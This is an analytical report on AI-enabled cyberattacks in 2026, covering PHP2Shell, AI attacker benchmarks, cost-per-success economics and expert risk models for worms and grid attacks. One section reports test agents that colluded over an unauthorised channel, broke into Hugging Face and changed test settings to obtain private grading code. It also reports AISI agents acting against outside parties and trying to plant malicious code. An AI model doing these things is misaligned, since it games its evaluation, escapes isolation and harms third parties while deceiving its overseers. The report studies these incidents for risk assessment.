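Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the next day (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Patching was much slower. On 22 October the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about one million on fixed ones, or about 2 per cent of the total. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell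 Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful break-ins by 22 October, even though the attackers had been faster than the defenders by every measure. Germany's cyber agency had expected "a much faster track of the attackers" when it was planning the release, its vice-president said.

Most of the attempts were useless. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, dozens of experts told Greig (2026) that the circulating exploits worked mainly in laboratory conditions. On ordinary servers, a standard protection that randomises where a program keeps things in memory obstructed them. Marcus Hutchins said this protection wasn't much of an obstacle to a careful attack on one target but did hinder mass attacks.

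Skilled people could get past it. The security company VulnCheck did, though its head of exploit development called the work "far from trivial". The chief executive of another company, Trail of Bits, described its unreleased exploit as "production-grade". SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports the first confirmed successes. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 on decoy servers that he had set up to favour the attacker. By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and the pace was still rising.

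Very few victims were found. On 25 October, the security firm Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. If the 25 servers were the only victims, that would be about one for every 1.6 million affected services. There are probably others that nobody has found or reported, especially if the intruders were spies. Even so, by 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

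Whittaker credits both secrecy, which mostly held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck looks like the stronger explanation. Early fixes protected the customers of the big hosting companies, but Censys still counted tens of millions of services on affected versions when the attempts reached the millions. That count may be too high, because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number. By contrast, a flaw in the web software React, disclosed in December 2025, was easy to exploit. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the exploit worked nearly every time on default settings, and it soon saw intruders at work on hacked systems.

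In PHP2Shell, attempts rose about a thousandfold within a day or so, but the number of confirmed break-ins hardly changed. Extra attempts achieve little if the chance of success is close to zero. Attackers needed the skill to make an exploit work reliably on servers with different settings, and being early didn't help those who lacked it. Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts something similar, because hurrying leaves less time to study the target. If a criminal gang had had a reliable exploit that same week, the result might have been very different, because so many servers were still unpatched.

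The case also shows that some timing figures mean little, because they depend on which event counts as exploitation. Counting the attempt of 17 October gives a time to exploit of minus four days, while counting from the first confirmed success on a decoy, or the first real victim, would give a later date. Companies also had trouble establishing basic facts. Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attack, and Unit 42 withdrew its statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

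### The cost of defending in a hurry

Some of the damage from PHP2Shell came from defenders' precautions. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline while Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. Customers who can't reach their bank's website lose out even if the bank shut it down itself.

A series of failures the following month may be a much larger example, though officials tied none of them to hackers. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that within six days, Microsoft's email service faltered around the world, every airport in the United States halted departures, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several large banks, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down. The halt to flights on 13 November was the country's longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to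 The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is 'fine'* (2026).

ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that US officials instead blamed the outages on the push to fix vulnerabilities. Wilson connects this push to AI, saying organisations now find bugs faster than their systems can absorb the fixes. If that is right, faster discovery of flaws did a great deal of damage in November without any attacker exploiting them.

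The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites that the aviation agency linked to its trouble, and a new router isn't necessarily a security fix. The Straits Times mentions layoffs and pressure from AI as other possible reasons systems had become less resilient. It could also be partly a coincidence that four failures happened close together, and people noticed because they were already nervous.

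More generally, former security officials say in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime. Suppose that skipping the tests on an update raises the chance of an outage from 1 to 10 per cent, and that an outage costs a company $200,000. Skipping the tests would then add $18,000 to the company's outage costs on average. If the tests take five days and a break-in would cost $1 million, skipping them saves money on average only if the chance of a break-in during those days is above about 0.36 per cent a day.

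For most companies, the real chance with PHP2Shell seems to have been far lower than that, though nobody could have known this on 21 October. Attackers can therefore cause losses merely because companies believe they are fast. The cost grows with the number of rushed updates, and a company that rushed out 100 in a year would suffer about nine extra outages, costing $1.8 million.

Automatic defences have the same problem. Golden Gate Institute imagines a retailer whose new AI security system works perfectly for ten months, then mistakes the rush of shoppers on Cyber Monday for an attack and blocks millions of them. A person has little time to check such a decision when an intruder needs only 29 minutes, so companies will have to accept that risk more often as attackers get faster.

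Estimating the harm from hurried defence more accurately would require independent investigations of outages like those in November. The federal board that used to review serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure, and the aviation agency and the contractor that was installing the router are investigating the grounded flights together.

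## What tests and field reports show about AI attackers

For most past attacks, researchers can only guess the attacker's skill, but they can measure an AI attacker's skill in a laboratory. They give a model a network to attack, see how far it gets, and then try a better model or a larger budget on the same network. These tests come closer than any loss data to showing the effect of skill when defences stay fixed, although they measure the attacker's success rather than the damage.

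### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and gets no human help.

Models have improved quickly on this test. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, got about as far as the later Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 averages 11 steps. By July 2026 the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

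Far fewer attempts complete all 32 steps. The table combines that assessment's figure for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The last column shows the success rate per step that would produce these results if every step were equally hard.

| Model | Complete attacks | Implied success per step |
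|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 10 | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 in 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 6 in 10 | 98.4% |

If skill is measured by how rarely a model fails at each step, GPT-5.5 was about 1.9 times as skilled as Kimi K3 and finished three times as often. That is a more than proportional gain, with an elasticity of about 1.7. Mythos Preview was about 2.3 times as skilled as GPT-5.5 but finished only twice as often, a less than proportional gain with an elasticity of about 0.8. This fits the theory of long attacks, in which returns to skill become less than proportional once the success rate per step passes about 97 per cent.

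The fit is loose, though. With ten attempts per model, the difference between three and six completions could easily be luck. The steps also aren't equally hard. If they were, a model that finishes one attack in ten would average about 12 steps, but Kimi K3 averaged 17. Its failures must have clustered at a few hard steps late in the attack, so a small improvement at those steps could matter more than a large improvement elsewhere.

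AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which means a tenfold increase in about 16 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. The exact margin is unclear because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

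A model that scores nearly 100 per cent on a test may be more skilled than the test can measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. The two models seemed about equally good until harder tests revealed a large gap in their ability to write exploits.

AISI's test networks have no defenders, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports results both with and without them. AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended networks and 0 to 55 per cent of the time when AI agents were defending. On one set of small networks, the best defensive strategies stopped every attack, for as little as $1.31 a session. On a simulated military network, the attacker ended up with none of the 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the attacker still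 got in, but it took three times as long and compromised 45 per cent fewer machines.

These results suggest that AI can reduce the damage done by attackers of a given capability, as well as increase that capability, at least where someone installs the defending agents. They probably overstate somewhat how well defenders would do on a real network, because a test network has no customers to disrupt when a suspicious machine is cut off. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for RAND, that evaluators now need tests with active defenders because AI has become too capable for the simpler ones. They acknowledge that such tests are much more expensive and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

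### What a bigger budget buys

A model's computing budget is usually counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, gave models far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size cost about twice as much as the one before.

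AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The success rate would be six times higher with 25 times the tokens, which is an elasticity of about 0.6. If another 25-fold increase also added 25 percentage points, the success rate would rise to 55 per cent and the elasticity would fall to about 0.2.

Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In Lohn and Jackson's formula for finding flaws, too, a better searcher gains more from extra effort. An attacker who gets a better model and more computing power at the same time could therefore gain more than one would predict from the two separate elasticities.

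The best way for an attacker to use its tokens depends on its goal. In AISI's example, 50 million tokens are enough for one long attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success, or for 25 short ones with a 5 per cent chance each. The short attempts produce 1.25 successes on average, about four times the long attempt's 0.3. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would do better with short attempts, and could keep adding more at a constant return as long as similar victims remained. A state trying to get into one particular ministry would choose the long attempt and face diminishing returns.

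An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so a thousand attempts would cost about $10,000. That is the budget RAND assumes for a single operation by one professional hacker (OC2).

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the average cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In one of Irregular's tests, a leading model succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time at $3.81 an attempt, so each success cost $224 on average. In a harder test, with a success rate of 4.16 per cent and a cost of about $40 an attempt, the average was $965. An attack that usually fails can therefore still be affordable for an ordinary criminal.

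Irregular limits this argument to attackers who can try repeatedly without consequences. Suppose that each attempt has a 1.7 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then closes the way in. The attacker has only about a 25 per cent chance of getting in before that happens, however much money it has. Raising the success rate tenfold, to 17 per cent, would increase that chance to about 77 per cent. An attacker facing an alert defender therefore stops benefiting from extra money quite early, but benefits from extra skill for longer.

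Prices differ widely between models. In July 2026, AISI put the cost of a full attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on the network as the others. But on the shorter tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of safeguards. AISI estimates that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A new level of skill may therefore be available first to a few supervised customers, then to far more attackers within a year. Those later attackers could cause most of the damage, even though the skill is no longer new.

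### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic could find no public benchmark hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits when it announced the model, but harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. Anthropic has since published results for two successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and for the less specialised Claude Opus 5. In one test, the models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 5 succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts, Mythos 5 in 88 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 98 per cent. The test left out some of the browser's outer protections, so these were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.

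A second test, on open-source software, measures finding flaws separately from exploiting them. All three models found some flaw in about 80 per cent of trials, so skill at finding flaws looks flat across them. Skill at exploiting the easier flaws has nearly reached its maximum, but skill at the hardest exploits has quadrupled from a very low base. Out of roughly 830 starting points, Opus 5 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1. An estimate of returns depends heavily on which of these skills limits the attack.

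OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested it on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, across Irregular's tests, a success cost about a third as much as with Sol. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford about three times as many successes of the same kind, before counting any tasks that only Astra can do.

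Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But in a test by OpenAI's own experts, Astra broke into a browser and an operating system with strong protections. It had up to 64 subordinate agents and received no advice. After 29 hours it broke into a build of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites this work as a reason for giving a model the company's highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", for the first time.

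The two evaluations used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. The larger effort in OpenAI's tests may also explain part of the difference. If so, which challenges a model fails to solve depends partly on how much effort goes into the test, and a list of unsolved challenges is a weak basis for a threat model.

Astra took 12 hours, while NSA analysts took nearly a year to find the flaw behind EternalBlue and write the exploit. But neither of Astra's exploits was elite, so neither would have made a worm like WannaCry on its own. The browser exploit worked when the browser opened a particular file, and the operating system exploit required the attacker to be on the machine already.

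Another of Astra's finds in Irregular's tests came closer to elite. It was a zero-day in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands, with the database program's privileges, on any vulnerable server they could reach over the network. Whether that would count as elite depends on those privileges and on how many such servers attackers can reach. Irregular was reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software, and the same skill reduces damage when it is used this way.

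Astra also progressed much further in some phases of an attack than in others. Google DeepMind had proposed in 2025 that evaluators measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for each phase, because reductions at a bottleneck matter most. Its researchers drew on about 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and built 50 challenges covering a whole attack. They concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers a breakthrough.

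That conclusion soon became outdated for some phases of an attack but still largely holds for others. In Irregular's separate tests of individual skills, Astra scored 100 per cent both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from its predecessor's 94 and 85 per cent respectively. At evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51 per cent.

If an attack needed one success of each kind, the chance of completing it would have risen only from about 41 per cent to 52 per cent. Any further gain would have to come from evasion, because the other kinds have no room to improve. Real attacks don't divide so neatly, and many victims have nobody watching for intruders, but evasion looks like the main obstacle to attacking victims who do have someone watching.

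### Agents that shared their work

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to write exploits. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

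Sharing discoveries made the agents more effective. According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents used other agents' discoveries to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. They didn't have to repeat the work behind those discoveries.

Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way into some system. If they work alone, three or four will typically get in. If they share what they find, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one finds a way in, and then all 700 can use it. In this example, sharing multiplies the average number of agents inside by almost 200.

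The effect of adding agents also depends on how many there already are. With 70 agents instead of 700, the chance that any of them finds the way in would be only about 30 per cent. Going from 70 to 700 therefore roughly triples the chance of a break-in and raises the expected number of agents that get in about 33-fold, an elasticity of about 1.5. Beyond 700, the chance of a break-in is already close to its maximum, so the expected number that get in grows roughly in proportion to the number deployed.

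More agents don't necessarily do more damage, since 700 agents inside one company can't steal the same data 700 times. Their number would matter far more if each agent used the shared discovery against a different victim with the same flaw, as copies of a worm do. At Hugging Face the agents concentrated on one victim and were looking for information about a test, so the incident doesn't show how much harm a group of this size could do if it were trying to cause harm.

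The known damage was mostly the disruption caused by responding. OpenAI paused some of its training of new models for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and held back some larger training runs for longer. Hugging Face lost some time fighting off the intruders. The first AI model it asked for help refused because of its safety rules (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Fortune). The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which helped it respond to the attack.

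AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller incident at AISI later that month. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Some found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left for them, so the sharing at Hugging Face was not unique. AISI found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer who reviewed the code rejected it. AISI judged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

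More capable models don't necessarily attempt more attacks of this kind. OpenAI later imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face test and gave its models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. That is reassuring about accidents, but it is little evidence of what a criminal could do with a model that follows instructions.

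### Attacks outside the laboratory

On 25 September 2026, a hacker set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites without supervision. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that the agents broke into about 100 companies over the next few weeks, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and spent about $5,000 on them, or about $50 per company breached.

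Early in the year, access brokers were charging an average of $439 for a way into a company, almost nine times this hacker's $50. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the $50 covers only the AI and not the hacker's time and equipment, and brokers may also sell better access. The $50 is also lower than the $224 and $965 that Irregular measured in its tests, probably because this hacker didn't need to solve any particular problem, and the agents could move on when they failed, as they did at more than nine in ten sites.

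This is the clearest case so far of AI replacing staff. The Chinese state operation that relied on Claude in 2025 had about 30 targets. A year later, one person could attack 40 times as many. If the success rate stayed at 8 per cent, breaches would grow in proportion to spending (an elasticity of 1), and $50,000 would buy about 1,000 of them. The success rate would presumably fall once attackers had already hit the weakest sites or several hackers were competing for them.

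Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes how AI could end the shortage of expert hackers that has protected small firms. A software company with 50 employees has rarely faced such hackers, because the few who existed had richer targets. Its safety depended more on that shortage than on its own defences. Irregular, which sells its expertise in such risks, also points out that AI only has to speed up the steps that used to require specialists to end the shortage, not run a whole attack.

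Extortion gangs have been slower to hand control to AI. Orange Cyberdefense tracked thousands of extortion cases in 2026 and found that AI had run none of them. People may have used AI for parts of the attacks, such as writing messages, and gangs have no reason to disclose how they broke in. But the finding makes sense if the gangs' main difficulty is persuading victims to pay rather than breaking in.

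AI will make it harder for investigators to judge attackers' skill from what they do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a year of real cases in which attackers misused AI. They question the usual assumption that technical sophistication, or the number of techniques an attacker uses, indicates how dangerous the attacker is. A novice with a good model can now use many techniques.

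Estimates of how damage grows with attackers' skill will therefore be even less reliable for future incidents than for past ones, unless investigators know which AI model an attacker used. A second RAND study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), recommends a shared database linking misuse of AI models to malicious activity elsewhere. AI companies see the misuse, while security companies mostly see the activity elsewhere.

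### From a finished test to a loss

A model that completes a test is still several steps away from causing any damage. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network that was designed to have a way through. It sets off no alarms and faces no penalty for clumsiness. UK AISI / CAISI note these limits and conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access.

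Some of these differences make real attacks harder than the test, but attackers can make an attack easier by choosing their targets. A tester assigns the model a network to attack, while a criminal can try 1,200 sites and continue with the 100 where the attack works. A test's success rate may therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended bank and understate how many others become victims.

Damage depends more on what happens afterwards, but most tests stop before that point, typically once the model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A criminal would still have to find something valuable, copy or lock it, and get paid. The tests measure only one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula, the success rate, though they also help to estimate how many attempts an attacker could afford. They don't help to estimate the damage each success does.

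The data on the September break-ins has the same gap, since Forlini reports the number of companies breached but not what they lost. If each had lost $83,000, the median in Verizon's insurance data, the total would be about $8 million, from attacks that used $5,000 worth of AI. The true figure could be close to zero if the hacker did nothing with the access, or far higher if one of the breaches stopped a factory.

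In another attack in October, a hacker used AI to attack the coding service OpenCode for at least two days and got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of its users. The hacker spent the users' money, and some lost as much as $1,700. These losses are far smaller than those from a ransomware attack on a manufacturer. Once OpenCode had shut the intruder out, running the attack for longer would have added little.

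The last step of sabotage is the hardest. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's second test network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That suggests AI can supply some of the specialist knowledge that made operations like Stuxnet slow and expensive. But a simulation can't test whether a model could sabotage a real plant without its engineers' unwritten knowledge.

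Everyday equipment may be more exposed than nuclear plants. Attackers have already targeted freezers in European supermarkets. Few hackers know much about refrigeration, but manufacturers publish manuals, and an AI model can read them all. One warm freezer spoils some of a shop's food, but if a chain controls the freezers in hundreds of shops through the same system, an attacker who understands one shop's freezers could spoil the stock in every shop, with little extra work for each.

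## What expert risk models assume about highly capable AI attackers

Tests of AI attackers measure how often attacks succeed but not how much damage they do, so forecasters have to estimate the damage. A few research groups have tried to do this by splitting the risk into parts and estimating each one. Most of their estimates rely on judgement because attacks as large as the ones they worry about are so rare. To make these estimates, each group also has to assume how damage grows with attackers' skill, and their assumptions differ.

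### Who could build a destructive worm, and who would

Halstead and Righetti modelled worms that destroy data. They sort attackers into five classes by the highest RAND level each can reach. For each class they estimate

chance of an attack in a year = capability × willingness

Capability is the chance that members of the class could build such a worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one of them would release it if they could. They then work out the chance that at least one class attacks and multiply it by the damage:

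expected damage = (1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)) × damage per worm

Here p₁ to p₅ are the chances for the five classes. The formula counts only the year's first major worm, because that worm might frighten people into improving their defences or inspire imitators.

The table gives Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates for a world in which AI stops improving. The last column multiplies the other three.

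| Class | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing | Attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyists (OC1) | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professionals (OC2) | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Most capable states (OC5) | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

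Together these give a 4.2 per cent chance of an attack in a year, or about one every 24 years. If the worm did $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya did, the expected damage would be about $420 million a year.

In this model, the people most able to build a destructive worm are the least willing to release one, so AI is dangerous mainly because it could give that ability to people who are willing. Extra skill doesn't make a state that can already build a worm more dangerous in the model, because the formula uses the same damage figure for every attacker. This is a big simplification, since NotPetya's skilled makers did several times the damage of WannaCry's careless ones with the same exploit. Halstead and Righetti themselves say AI could prevent the sort of coding errors that limited WannaCry.

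### Giving the exploit to more people

Halstead and Righetti imagine a scenario, "Elite Exploit Uplift", in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets 25 per cent of individual professional hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. This would be an enormous jump, since by their rough calculation EternalBlue cost the NSA between $182,000 and $910,000 to develop, while an individual professional has at most $10,000 to spend on an operation.

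An elite exploit is probably harder to write now than when EternalBlue was written. EternalBlue worked alone, but an attacker today would probably have to chain three or four exploits to get the same control. If an AI model can write each exploit in a chain of four 50 per cent of the time, it completes the whole chain about 6 per cent of the time. If it can write each one 80 per cent of the time, it completes the chain about 41 per cent of the time. The risk model's single figure for capability could therefore rise very steeply as AI improves.

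If the professionals' figure for elite exploits rises from 0.1 to 25 per cent and nothing else in the table changes, the yearly chance of a worm attack rises only from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent. Although the exploit may well be the hardest step, the increase is small because only 8 per cent of these hackers could do the rest of the work. If AI did that work for them too, the yearly chance would be about 25 per cent.

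They themselves estimate that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. The version in which AI does all the work would add about $2 billion if the worm does as much damage as NotPetya.

The model also gives very little weight to the number of attackers. It treats all members of a class as equally capable, so a 25 per cent capability means a 25 per cent chance that all of them can build a worm and a 75 per cent chance that none can. But if ten willing hackers each had an independent 25 per cent chance of being able to build one, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them could. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

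### What the survey respondents thought

Halstead and Righetti also ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025, 21 replied, including eight experts, and in a second wave that winter, 17 replied, including four experts. The respondents had read a 16-page summary of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

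The respondents gave larger figures than the model's when asked directly about the overall risk. With Elite Exploit Uplift, their median estimate of the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Some of the gap arises because these answers cover every worm in the year rather than just the first.

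They also imply that respondents expected at least about $2 billion of damage a year even without the uplift. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused $11 billion to $14 billion of damage on Halstead and Righetti's figures, which averages less than $1 billion a year since 2009. The respondents could still be right, because most of a heavy-tailed total comes from rare, enormous losses that can easily be absent from a short record.

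The groups disagreed far more about willingness than about skill. The median expert gave a 35 per cent chance that one of the most capable states would be willing to release such a worm, while the authors gave 3 per cent. For criminal groups, the median superforecaster gave 90 per cent and the authors 4 per cent. The formula gives very different results for the present depending on which group's medians go into it.

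| Whose medians | Chance of a destructive worm in a year | Chance of seven years without one |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 4% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 13% |
| Experts | 38% | 4% |

No major worm appeared from 2018 to 2024, which fits Halstead and Righetti's figures much better than the experts'. Combining medians from separate questions is crude, because possibly no single respondent held all of those views. Halstead and Righetti nonetheless report broad agreement on the order of magnitude of the risk. On these numbers, a forecaster would learn more by finding out how much states and gangs hold back than by measuring their skill more precisely.

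The assumptions about AI models are close to a worst case. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards, and the formula leaves out any benefit to defenders. The median respondent in each group thought the risk would be lower if companies kept the model on their own servers with safeguards, or gave trusted defenders a four-month head start. Respondents disagreed widely about how much lower. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some said that releasing the model openly afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

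Halstead and Righetti recommend treating all these figures as rough guides to the order of magnitude. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Nobody can check most of the answers, because the questions were hypothetical.

The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but these dates already look too late. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that an openly available model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their definition. AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, such a model would arrive by about the end of 2026.

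In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published before the study, Halstead described his team as leaning towards "the more cyber-chill takes", partly because past attacks had done so little damage by world standards. He also thought that an AI able to break into the most secure systems would be very close to artificial general intelligence.

### A week without power

GovAI has also studied an attack that needs much more than one good exploit. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that doing $100 billion of damage through the American grid would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

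An attack that left 100 million people without power for a week would cause about 17 billion person-hours of outage. That is about 12,000 times as much as the 2015 attack on Ukraine, which cut off power to 230,000 people for up to six hours, or 1.4 million person-hours.

An attacker could try to physically damage important equipment, or could set off a cascading blackout, in which one failure causes the next, and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single hard technical step in either approach. Attackers appear to be limited by their ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

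If each target needs a team of five for a year, attacking 100 targets in a year takes 500 people. An AI model that replaces one specialist in every team cuts that to 400, but few additional organisations could field 400 people. An AI model that does four fifths of each person's work cuts it to 100, the size of an OC4 operation. An AI model with broad skills would therefore help attackers much more here than one with a narrow skill.

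Damage could also rise very steeply with skill around the point where the grid fails. Suppose a lasting blackout requires the attacker to disable at least 50 of 100 targets at once, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. If the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of success at each target, its chance of causing the blackout is about 3 per cent. That rises to 54 per cent if its chance at each target is 50 per cent, and to 98 per cent if it is 60 per cent. An attacker far below that point could double its skill and still have almost no chance of causing the blackout.

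GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions against grid attacks. An AI model that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it, and fear of retaliation seems to hold them back outside wartime, so it is unclear how much risk AI would add by making the attack easier for them. GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and suggests they may be more useful thresholds.

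AI might remove the limit on how much attackers can coordinate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI programs could search for flaws continuously, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on several targets at once. Hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging Face a year later, but they attacked one target rather than a hundred different control systems.

Attacks on infrastructure have also become more common. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026, and that cyberattacks hit more than 100 American water facilities the same month. A hundred is within the range of targets GovAI mentions. But the failure of one water facility doesn't bring down others, as a failure in part of a grid can, and an attack doesn't necessarily stop a facility from working. Grid operators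 also keep spare capacity in case they lose a single power plant.

### Why skill is worth more in one model than in the other

The two GovAI studies describe different kinds of work, which is why they seem to disagree about the value of skill. A worm reuses one exploit and spreads without anyone coordinating the attack on each victim. Attackers targeting a power grid have to prepare for each site, act at the right time and then keep repair crews from undoing the damage.

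How much attackers could save by using AI to write software depends on the operation. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that the whole Stuxnet operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies and mock centrifuges for testing. The malware and exploits accounted for $3 million to $20 million of that. If AI had written all the software for free, the attackers would have saved at most 2 per cent. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti put the exploit at between a third and 95 per cent of the labour, depending on their assumptions.

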